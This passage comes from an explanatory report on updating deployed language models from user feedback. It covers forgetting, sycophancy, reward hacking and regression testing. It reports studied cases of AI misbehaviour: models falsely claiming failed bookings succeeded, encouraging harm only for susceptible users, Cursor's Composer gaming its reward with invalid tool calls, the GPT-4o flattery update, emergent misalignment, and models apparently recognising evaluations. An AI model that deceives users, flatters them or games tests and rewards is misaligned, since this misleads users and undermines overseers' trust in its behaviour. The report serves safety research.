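where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on that task. The guarantee is weak in practice. To ensure a loss of no more than 5 points on answers of 100 tokens, with B = 1, the divergence would have to stay below 0.00005 per token. Their conclusion that the usual penalty doesn't reliably help also fits their other models better than this one, where GRPO lost 6.5 points with the penalty and 10.9 without it.

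Like earlier methods, their own penalises changes in weights. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them, so it needs neither old examples nor importance calculations. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size barely helped. These results come from one team using its own benchmark, with models of at most 8 billion weights.

All these reinforcement learning experiments used tasks where software could check whether an answer was right. They don't test whether learning from thumbs-up votes protects old abilities equally well.

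### Self-distillation

Often a developer has a good answer but no way to score new ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the good answer as an example instead of a target. One copy of the model writes a letter from the request alone. A second copy, the teacher, also sees the receptionist's corrected letter as an example. At each token of the first copy's letter, training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's. Kleine Buening and colleagues do much the same with a user's follow-up message in place of the corrected letter.

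Showing a model examples in its prompt changes its behaviour less than fine-tuning on them does. Self-distillation uses the model with examples in its prompt as a teacher, and trains the model without them to match it. In a test of choosing software tools, the teacher solved every task, while the same model without examples solved 42%. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples. When a 7-billion-parameter model learned three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with supervised fine-tuning.

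Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and needed 2.5 times the computation. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from an example in its input. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but scored four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. The trained model sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it had been given no such text, because the teacher had used those phrases.

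Fallah and colleagues' continual learning service also did best with self-distillation. After training the model on each group of scenarios, they tested it on groups it had not yet seen. It averaged 61.2% with self-distillation and about 37% with the other two training methods. They repeated the experiment nine times, but took all 100 scenarios from the same category of one benchmark and reported no test of unrelated abilities.

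Self-distillation did much worse across different subjects. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, with a teacher that received feedback. The score on a hard mathematics test rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, but fell to 34.4% by the end. Tool use fell to 9.9%, far below its starting level. Reinforcement learning with GRPO gained less at first, but finished above the original model in every category.

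Because the teacher gives a signal for every token, it reinforces its own quirks of wording and mistaken reasoning along with the right answer. A teacher with fixed weights becomes outdated as the model improves, but one that keeps copying the model's latest weights can pass the model's own errors back to it. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way toward the model's at every step, the model's scores fell almost to zero after the third subject. In a test on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only occasionally raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

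The four-subject test is more relevant to a deployed assistant, since its users might correct letters and then spreadsheets on the same day.

### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning confines each update to a small part of the model. It requires a memory layer, a large table of slots from which the model retrieves only a few for each token. Lin and colleagues built a model with 1.3 billion weights and a memory layer of a million slots. The model makes four lookups per token and retrieves 32 slots in each.

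Some slots serve general purposes, such as grammar, so updating every slot that a new fact uses can still cause forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. They record which slots the model uses in 1,000 batches of ordinary text and give each slot the score

(share of lookups in the new batch) × ln(1,001 / (ordinary batches that use the slot + 1)).

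A slot that gets 5% of the new lookups and appears in nine ordinary batches scores 0.05 × ln(100.1) ≈ 0.23, but a slot that gets 10% and appears in every ordinary batch scores zero. The program updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment on facts, and leaves everything else unchanged.

"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" compares three ways of teaching a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using paraphrases of each fact to fill a batch. Full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a separate question-answering test by 89%, and training a LoRA adapter lowered it by 71%. Updating only selected slots in the model's memory layer lowered it by 11%, and the model learned as many new facts.

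Ordinary models have no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already-trained models and also reports little forgetting. Both papers mainly test factual knowledge, and a habit such as refusing dangerous requests may not depend on a few identifiable slots. Learning a fact from a single batch is also a privacy risk when the fact is personal, such as the date of Mrs Adeyemi's appointment.

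### Preserving mistakes and private data

A method that protects old behaviour can also protect the mistake a user is trying to correct. Suppose a user tells the two-weight model that the right answer to task A was always 0.5, not 1. If the developer replays one old example with the answer 1 for every correction, the model's answer converges to 0.75. EWC with λ = 1 gives the same result. Three old examples per correction, or λ = 3, give 0.875. The developer has to find and remove the old examples that the correction contradicts.

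On-policy training has trouble correcting mistakes that the model almost always makes, because it can reward a correct answer only when the model writes one. If the assistant puts the day first in one of every 1,000 attempts, eight attempts at a letter have less than a 1% chance of producing a correct date to reward. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to produce a correct answer first. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar weakness in self-distillation when they tried to train a model that answers directly to reason in writing first.

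Replay creates a privacy problem if the store contains users' conversations. Someone who steals the store can read Mrs Adeyemi's letter without extracting it from the model. Each update that replays the letter uses more of the privacy budget. The developer also has to delete the letter from the store if she asks.

Replaying public text or examples by paid writers avoids most of this, but doesn't stop the model forgetting what it learned from earlier users. The model could instead write its own practice examples, but these might include letters it has memorised.

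### One adapter per user or one shared model

Many of these conflicts shrink if each user has a separate adapter and the developer never trains the shared base model on user feedback.

| | One adapter per user | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Can damage only that user's assistant | Can damage everyone's |
| What it learns from | One person's corrections, often few | Corrections from all users |
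| Cost | Separate storage, training and testing for each user | One model to store, train and test |
| Private data and false feedback | Stay in one adapter | Can affect answers to anyone |
| Deleting a user's data | Delete the adapter and the stored feedback | Retrain, or try to unlearn |

Storing many adapters is affordable. An adapter that adds two thin 4,096-by-16 tables to each of 200 large tables has about 26 million numbers, or 52 megabytes at two bytes each, so a million adapters would take up about 52 terabytes. Training and testing them would be much harder, and a developer who improves the base model may have to retrain them all.

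An adapter trained on one person's data can also deteriorate, as in Kim and Kim's experiment with researchers' abstracts. Kim and Kim address this by training on only part of the data. They select texts that the current adapter predicts worse than the untrained model does, which may show that the user's preferences have changed, and filter out badly formed text. They report that this selection improved results by 8.0% over training on all the data.

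They also keep the texts that the adapter still predicts badly after training. When a similar request arrives, the model calculates its next-token probabilities with and without these texts in its context, and the software averages the two. This improved results by up to 23.2% over using the adapter alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from stored text, which raises the same privacy problem as replay.

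Separate adapters also stop useful corrections from reaching other users. If one clinic teaches its assistant the correct name of a new drug, every other clinic has to do the same. A developer could use something like Li and colleagues' distinction between Fixes and Specs to keep personal preferences in users' adapters and train the shared model only on corrections that apply to everyone. The shared model would then need protection against forgetting only when it is trained on those corrections.

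### Evidence from larger models

Separate adapters protect users from one another at any model size, because training one adapter can't change another.

Replay has the best experimental support in a large model. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that RLHF lowered the scores of GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion weights on several public language tests. Mixing in updates on the kind of text used in the original training greatly reduced these drops, and worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. They tested a single round of RLHF, not a long series of updates from a service's users.

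The evidence for the other methods comes from much smaller models. The largest had 8 billion weights in Chen and colleagues' comparison, 14 billion in the self-distillation experiments on science questions and 1.3 billion in Lin and colleagues' work on memory layers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in the largest models. Self-distillation worked better in larger models on science questions, but that trend was measured on only one task and one family of models.

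Cursor's Composer is the closest example of a test of on-policy training in a deployed product, but the company has not published measurements of what the model forgets over a long series of updates.

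## How training on approval changes behaviour

An update can leave all of an assistant's abilities intact and still make it behave worse. Developers want accurate, useful answers, but the score they train a model to raise can only count stand-ins for these, such as thumbs-up clicks or a reward model's predictions of them. Anthropic uses the term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the letter of a model's training but not the spirit. Reward hacking, a closely related term, means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is computed. When the score comes from users, one flaw is that people like to hear they are right. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

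### How a small preference grows

Suppose the receptionist writes a notice about the clinic's move to a new building, leaves out the address, and asks the assistant whether the notice is ready to send. The assistant calls it perfect in 10% of its attempts and points out the missing address in the other 90%. Users approve of the flattering answer 80% of the time and the honest one 60% of the time, so the answers earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.6.

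When training balances reward against a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible result has an exact formula:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the flattering answer gets 0.1 × e⁸ ≈ 298 and the honest one gets 0.9 × e⁶ ≈ 363. Dividing 298 by the total of 661 gives 45%, so one update has made flattery more than four times as common.

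What happens next depends on which version serves as the reference model.

| Update | Flattery if the original model stays the reference | Flattery if each update takes the last version as its reference | KL divergence from the last version | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Second | 45% | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Third | 45% | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |

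The two divergence columns show the case where the reference moves. A developer who compares each version only with the one before would see the changes getting smaller, even as the model moves further from the original. Keeping the original as the reference stops the divergence from growing, but it also limits how much the model can learn from good corrections.

If the reference model is also updated each time, a heavier penalty slows the rise in flattery but does not stop it. With β = 1, one update raises flattery from 10% to 12%, but ten raise it to 45%. A service that updates every few hours could reach that level within days. Rare behaviour can also grow unnoticed at first. If flattery starts at 0.1% and β = 0.1, it reaches 0.7% after one update, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four.

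These figures assume that users' tastes stay the same and that training reaches the best possible result. Real training only approximates it.

### When approval favours agreement

Under the same formula, training can also make a model more honest, if honest answers get higher rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes a model less honest instead. If training is gentle, the result depends on the average rewards, as in the example of the notice. If it is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

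Suppose nine in ten flattering answers score 0.5 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 1.0. Their average is 0.55, below the honest answer's 0.6. With β = 1, the share of flattering answers falls slightly, from 10% to 9.7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 39%, because the charming answers become much more common.

A reward model can favour correcting the user even when most of the raters' votes go to answers that agree with the user. In the usual formula for learning from comparisons, the direction depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose 60% prefer it in each of nine comparisons and 2% prefer it in a tenth. Agreeing answers win 54% of the votes overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.02, so the reward model very slightly favours correcting the user.

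Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers to choose from increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

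Users may reward agreement more often than paid annotators do, because they rate answers to their own questions and may favour those that match what they already believe. Annotators usually rate answers to somebody else's questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

They also propose subtracting just enough from the reward for answers that endorse a false claim to stop sycophancy from growing. In the example of the notice, subtracting 0.2 would be just enough to keep flattery at 10%, but would not reduce it. The developer would also need software that reliably detects agreement with false claims, and training against an unreliable detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

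Sycophancy can also arise without training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints with about 7 to 8 billion weights, ranging from pretrained models to finished assistants. Every model, including those with no assistant training, favoured an answer more when someone in the prompt claimed it was right, and more still when that person was a professor. The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects was largely absent before assistant training but present in every checkpoint after it. Some of those later checkpoints had received only supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who never trained on ratings could still end up with a model that gives in to objections.

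Yao and colleagues also point out that the number of changed answers can be a misleading measure of a remark's influence. A remark that triples the odds of the wrong answer will change a model's answer if the model rated the right one twice as likely, but a more influential remark that multiplies those odds by ten will not if the model rated the right one 20 times as likely. When a user objected without giving reasons and named an alternative, most of the finished assistants gave up confident answers about as often as uncertain ones. They seemed to be complying with the disagreement, since such an objection should count for less against a confident answer.

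### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI said the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

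A simplified example shows how changes that are safe separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks score them 0.6 and 0.8. If one change shifts 30% of the weight to signals that score answers as the clicks do, the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.59. If two changes together shift 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.64. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

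The company calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model with the changes removed one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks did not catch the problem. Results from its fixed tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release covered mainly harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that test measured much the same reactions that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly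 off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

A New York Times report, which Khaleej Times and The Star (2025) carried as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds employees' accounts. Users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, management approved the release to prioritise engagement. OpenAI's account mentions users' positive response, but not engagement as a goal.

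By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. OpenAI then rolled back to the March version, which The Decoder notes had sycophancy problems of its own. The Star reports that in March, OpenAI's leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

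OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and now promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not say it would stop training on user feedback.

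### What users approve of

Data from Anthropic's Claude also suggest that users' approval can reward harmful answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy, or writing every message a user sends to a partner. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

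The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had acted on Claude's words, and often regretted it. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations lower ratings mainly when they have noticed the harm.

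A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more answers did not change the rate of harmful ones much. This fits OpenAI's account, in which a broader reward signal had limited the effect of users' preference for agreement. However, this reward model did not actively discourage the harmful answers either.

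### Learning whom to mislead

Repeated training on users' ratings can teach a model to deceive and manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they had the updated model talk to more simulated users and trained it on the new ratings with KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

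In one setting tested by Williams and colleagues, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the failure, so to get better ratings it learned to falsely claim success or to talk them out of the trip. In Kongsilp's customer-service tests, customers also thanked an assistant for tasks it had not completed.

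In a second setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged them. The model had already been through safety training and at first almost always gave sensible advice, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. It also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the drawbacks when someone was unsure about trying something harmful.

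Not everyone rewards such answers, so the researchers repeated the drug-and-violence setting with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. This still happened when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

The formula for flattery applies to each prompt separately, which helps explain why the 98% of users who weren't susceptible offered no protection. If susceptible users write recognisably different prompts, their approval alone determines the rewards for those prompts. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually can't tell from the prompt who will rate its answer.

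Two defences worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it made the deception subtler. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them.

Existing tests also missed much of the damage. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and they matched the original model's when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the model safer for susceptible users. When the researchers asked a model to reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

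Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma models with up to 27 billion weights, but their experiments involved no real users. They chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the setting about trying something harmful was unrealistic. The experiments show what a model can learn if some users consistently reward harm, but not how many real users do so or whether a commercial developer's other reward signals would prevent the model from learning this.

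### Reward hacking in live products

Meta has tested training on approval with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about 0.1% of replies. They added this prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, used the combined reward to train a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

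| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart as they leave a chat, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the model wished them well each time. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. By contrast, OpenAI's testers complained that GPT-4o tried too hard to keep people talking. The direction of drift seems to depend on which user reaction the developer trains on.

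Han and colleagues used a KL penalty, but it did not prevent the goodbyes. They recommend trying different reward weights, and suggest that a future version could reward predicted hearts only when a reply is also helpful.

Cursor's Composer learned to exploit a gap in its reward. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to use a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as negative examples.

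Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

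In both cases the model learned to score zero when an attempt would probably have scored below zero. Cursor deliberately gave Tab the same option, and it shows nothing when the user is unlikely to accept a suggestion. But a broken tool call does not help a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a greater risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will react badly, so each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

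That condition did not hold at OpenAI or Meta. People in OpenAI's A/B test liked the sycophantic version, and Meta's users sent the most hearts to the version with the most unnecessary goodbyes. Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by tracking how often the model edited code, and does not say that users' reactions exposed them. The argument is stronger for cheating that stops users from getting what they asked for, such as code that doesn't run, than for flaws that users enjoy or can't see.

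Users helped expose GPT-4o's flattery, but only after its full release, when public criticism followed. Complaints from a few people can alert a company to a flaw even when the average rating is favourable, but by then the flawed version is already in use.

### When one bad habit spreads

The models described so far learned behaviour that their rewards directly encouraged, but training can also change behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

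*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested the effect on four models, including GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. Another model scored 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. The scores fell for all four models after training on insecure code.

One explanation is that a model can learn to write insecure code either by adopting a narrow rule about code or by becoming more like someone who doesn't care about harming users. The second change also affects the model's behaviour on every other subject. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites evidence that this broader change is easier for a model to learn, and that internal features resembling personas help to cause it.

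Bad behaviour spreads unevenly, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the models' internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly they would answer it afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

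Reward hacking can spread in a similar way. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in other situations. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues found that a large model trained on many tasks it could cheat at misbehaved severely in simulations, though it seemed well behaved where there was no clear grader or reward. Anthropic can't simply remove every opportunity to cheat from training, and it says in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

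Most of this evidence comes from data much narrower than ordinary feedback. A week of corrections to letters, spreadsheets and recipes is mostly harmless and contains few examples of any one kind of harm. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites researchers who object that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and who recommend mixing in ordinary examples. But it also cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird classifications shifted a model's apparent identity, so even harmless data can have unexpected effects.

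Williams and colleagues provide the closest evidence on feedback itself. The harmful behaviour their models learned in one setting often appeared in the others, even though none of the training text was deliberately harmful. But the simulated users had rewarded that behaviour over successive training rounds, so one mistaken thumbs-up on a letter is unlikely to have the same effect.

A flaw in the reward is a more plausible cause in a commercial product, because it can reinforce the same kind of cheating thousands of times, whatever the users intend. Composer's broken tool calls are an example. Jackson and colleagues explain how they removed the incentive, but report no tests of whether the model had also become less honest elsewhere in its work.

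## Testing, limiting and reversing updates

Cursor tests every checkpoint before release, but Composer still asked programmers too many questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem by monitoring live use. A developer can test an update before release, compare it with an older approved version, release it gradually and monitor live use. If these measures fail to stop a bad update, the developer can roll it back.

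### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a new version can still do what an older one could. The clinic's developer might keep a fixed set of requests with known good answers, run every checkpoint on them and count the failures. Using the same requests each time makes scores from different months comparable. These tests catch sudden losses, but only in the abilities the developer thought to include.

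A small test set also misses small losses. Suppose the current version fails on 2% of requests and the new one on 3%. On 200 requests, that means about four failures against six, which could easily be chance. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates and detects this rise 80% of the time needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

test cases for each version. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. Detecting a rise to only 2.5% would take about 13,800.

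Testing both versions on the same requests reduces the number of cases needed, because the developer can focus on the requests where the results differ. If 1.5% of requests succeed only with the old version and 0.5% succeed only with the new one, about 1,600 cases are enough to detect the decline.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the fixed one. It also counts how often two consecutive versions give different kinds of response to the same request, such as answering or declining. If an update makes the assistant refuse 1% of requests that it used to answer, and answer another 1% that it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same, but this count shows a change on 2% of requests. The count doesn't include errors within an answer, such as a wrong date in a letter, so the developer has to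 check the content separately.

### Safety and privacy tests

In a safety test, the developer gives the new version harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that refuses too much.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change such tests can detect. He compared two sets of answers from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. With 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, he could reliably detect a drop of about three percentage points in a model that gave acceptable answers 95% of the time. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change he could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points.

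Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 pieces of medical advice. He varied the share of subtly harmful advice and repeated the self-interest questions, such as whether the model would decline resources its task didn't need. The table shows the percentage-point change in acceptable answers compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

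| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Operators sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would approve the 75% version, which could behave badly in a product with reasoning off. Kaplan used deliberately harmful data, and only one of his two models could reason, so it is unclear how often ordinary updates cause drift that tests with reasoning on would miss.

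Developers should test for privacy leaks separately, because checks of refusals and general ability can miss them. They can try to extract planted secrets from the model, and can also compare the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to those secrets, as an attacker would. Later training can expose old text, so developers should test again for earlier secrets after every update.

Adding a check helps only if it catches bad updates that the others miss. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if two checks each miss 20% of bad updates, both miss only 4% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they miss the same updates. A thumbs-up count and an A/B test of user satisfaction are close to the second case.

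### Comparison with a fixed anchor

A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor can approve a long decline in small steps. If each release raises the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points, starting from 2%, and a new version comes out every five hours, the rate will double in just over eight days. To measure the total decline, the developer keeps the starting version as an anchor, a fixed point of comparison.

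| Releases since the anchor | Time | Failure rate | Cases per version needed to detect the change from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 2.05% | About 1.2 million |
| 20 | About 4 days | 3% | About 3,800 |
| 100 | About 3 weeks | 7% | About 270 |

Nobody runs a million tests every five hours, so comparing each version with the previous one would almost never reveal the decline. After 100 releases, the loss is 5 points, which a few hundred tests against the anchor would reveal. The comparison with the previous version is still necessary, because a version can be much better than the anchor but worse in some way than the previous version.

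*ContinualDrive* (2026) measures the total loss in self-driving software by scoring repeatedly updated driving planners against the version first deployed. After a series of updates to all its weights, one planner's score fell by 0.27 from an original 0.528 in tests where its own driving affected what happened next.

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes releasing an update only if it improves on the current version in at least one chosen respect and does not fall more than a set margin below the anchor on any protected ability. Because the results must show that any loss is within the margin, a small test makes approval harder, whereas in ordinary regression testing a small test makes approval easier because it detects fewer losses.

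Eventually the anchor becomes outdated and the developer has to replace it. Lonkar would allow this only after the developer tests the new anchor directly against the old one, with a separate limit on losses. If versions may fall up to 1 point below the current anchor, and each new anchor may fall up to 0.5 points below the last, the total loss after four replacements can be at most 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 points. This limit holds only if the tests and the kinds of request they represent stay the same.

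*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate that runs every earlier release's tests and rejects a candidate whose accuracy on any of them drops by more than 5 points. The gate also treats a missing measurement as a failure. The 5-point limit stops gradual decline only if the gate measures the drop from the earlier release's score rather than the latest release's.

Each additional test is another chance to approve a bad update by mistake. Lonkar's method limits the chance of ever doing so to 5% by allowing each test a smaller share of that risk than the one before, so the hundredth test needs about three times as many cases as the first.

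The scores may also be too high. In Lonkar's simulations, a gate that relied only on a scoring program whose scores were too high approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates. When the gate also checked the program against a more reliable reference, it approved no harmful updates. But with 5,000 cases in each sample, this gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good updates, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all. Lonkar has not tested the method on a real product.

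If the scoring program is a language model, its provider may update it. *Who Drifted* (2026) therefore keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Because these answers stay the same, a change in the program's scores for them means that the program has changed.

### How tests lose their value

A test stops being informative once the model has trained on it. If auditors test a service that learns from its conversations, their questions can enter the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such a system may learn to pass its evaluations rather than to be safe.

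*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) examined a system that used a confidence threshold meant to guarantee a certain level of reliability. After an update, the system chose a new threshold using examples the model had just trained on, and reliability often fell below the guaranteed level when new kinds of request arrived. Choosing the threshold using only examples kept out of training reduced the share of periods below that level by 9.2 percentage points.

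A test's results also become less reliable when developers use them to choose between checkpoints, even if they never train on the test. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 3%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 3,800 cases. By chance, the best will appear to fail about 2.5% of the time. To avoid this, *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* hides the release tests' results from the program that proposes updates, and uses its final test set only once.

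Keeping the questions secret does not help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. He found as much drift on his own most test-like questions as on the others, but he can't rule out that recognising the test affected the results.

A model can also behave well on tests simply because the tests resemble its safety training. According to Kaplan, Anthropic researchers used chats to give more safety training to the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

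### Measuring drift inside the model

Behavioural tests can require thousands of answers. A developer can also examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, in research with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software finds the sycophancy vector by averaging the activations from sycophantic answers and subtracting the average from answers without the trait. If an update shifts the model's activations in that direction, the model may have become more sycophantic.

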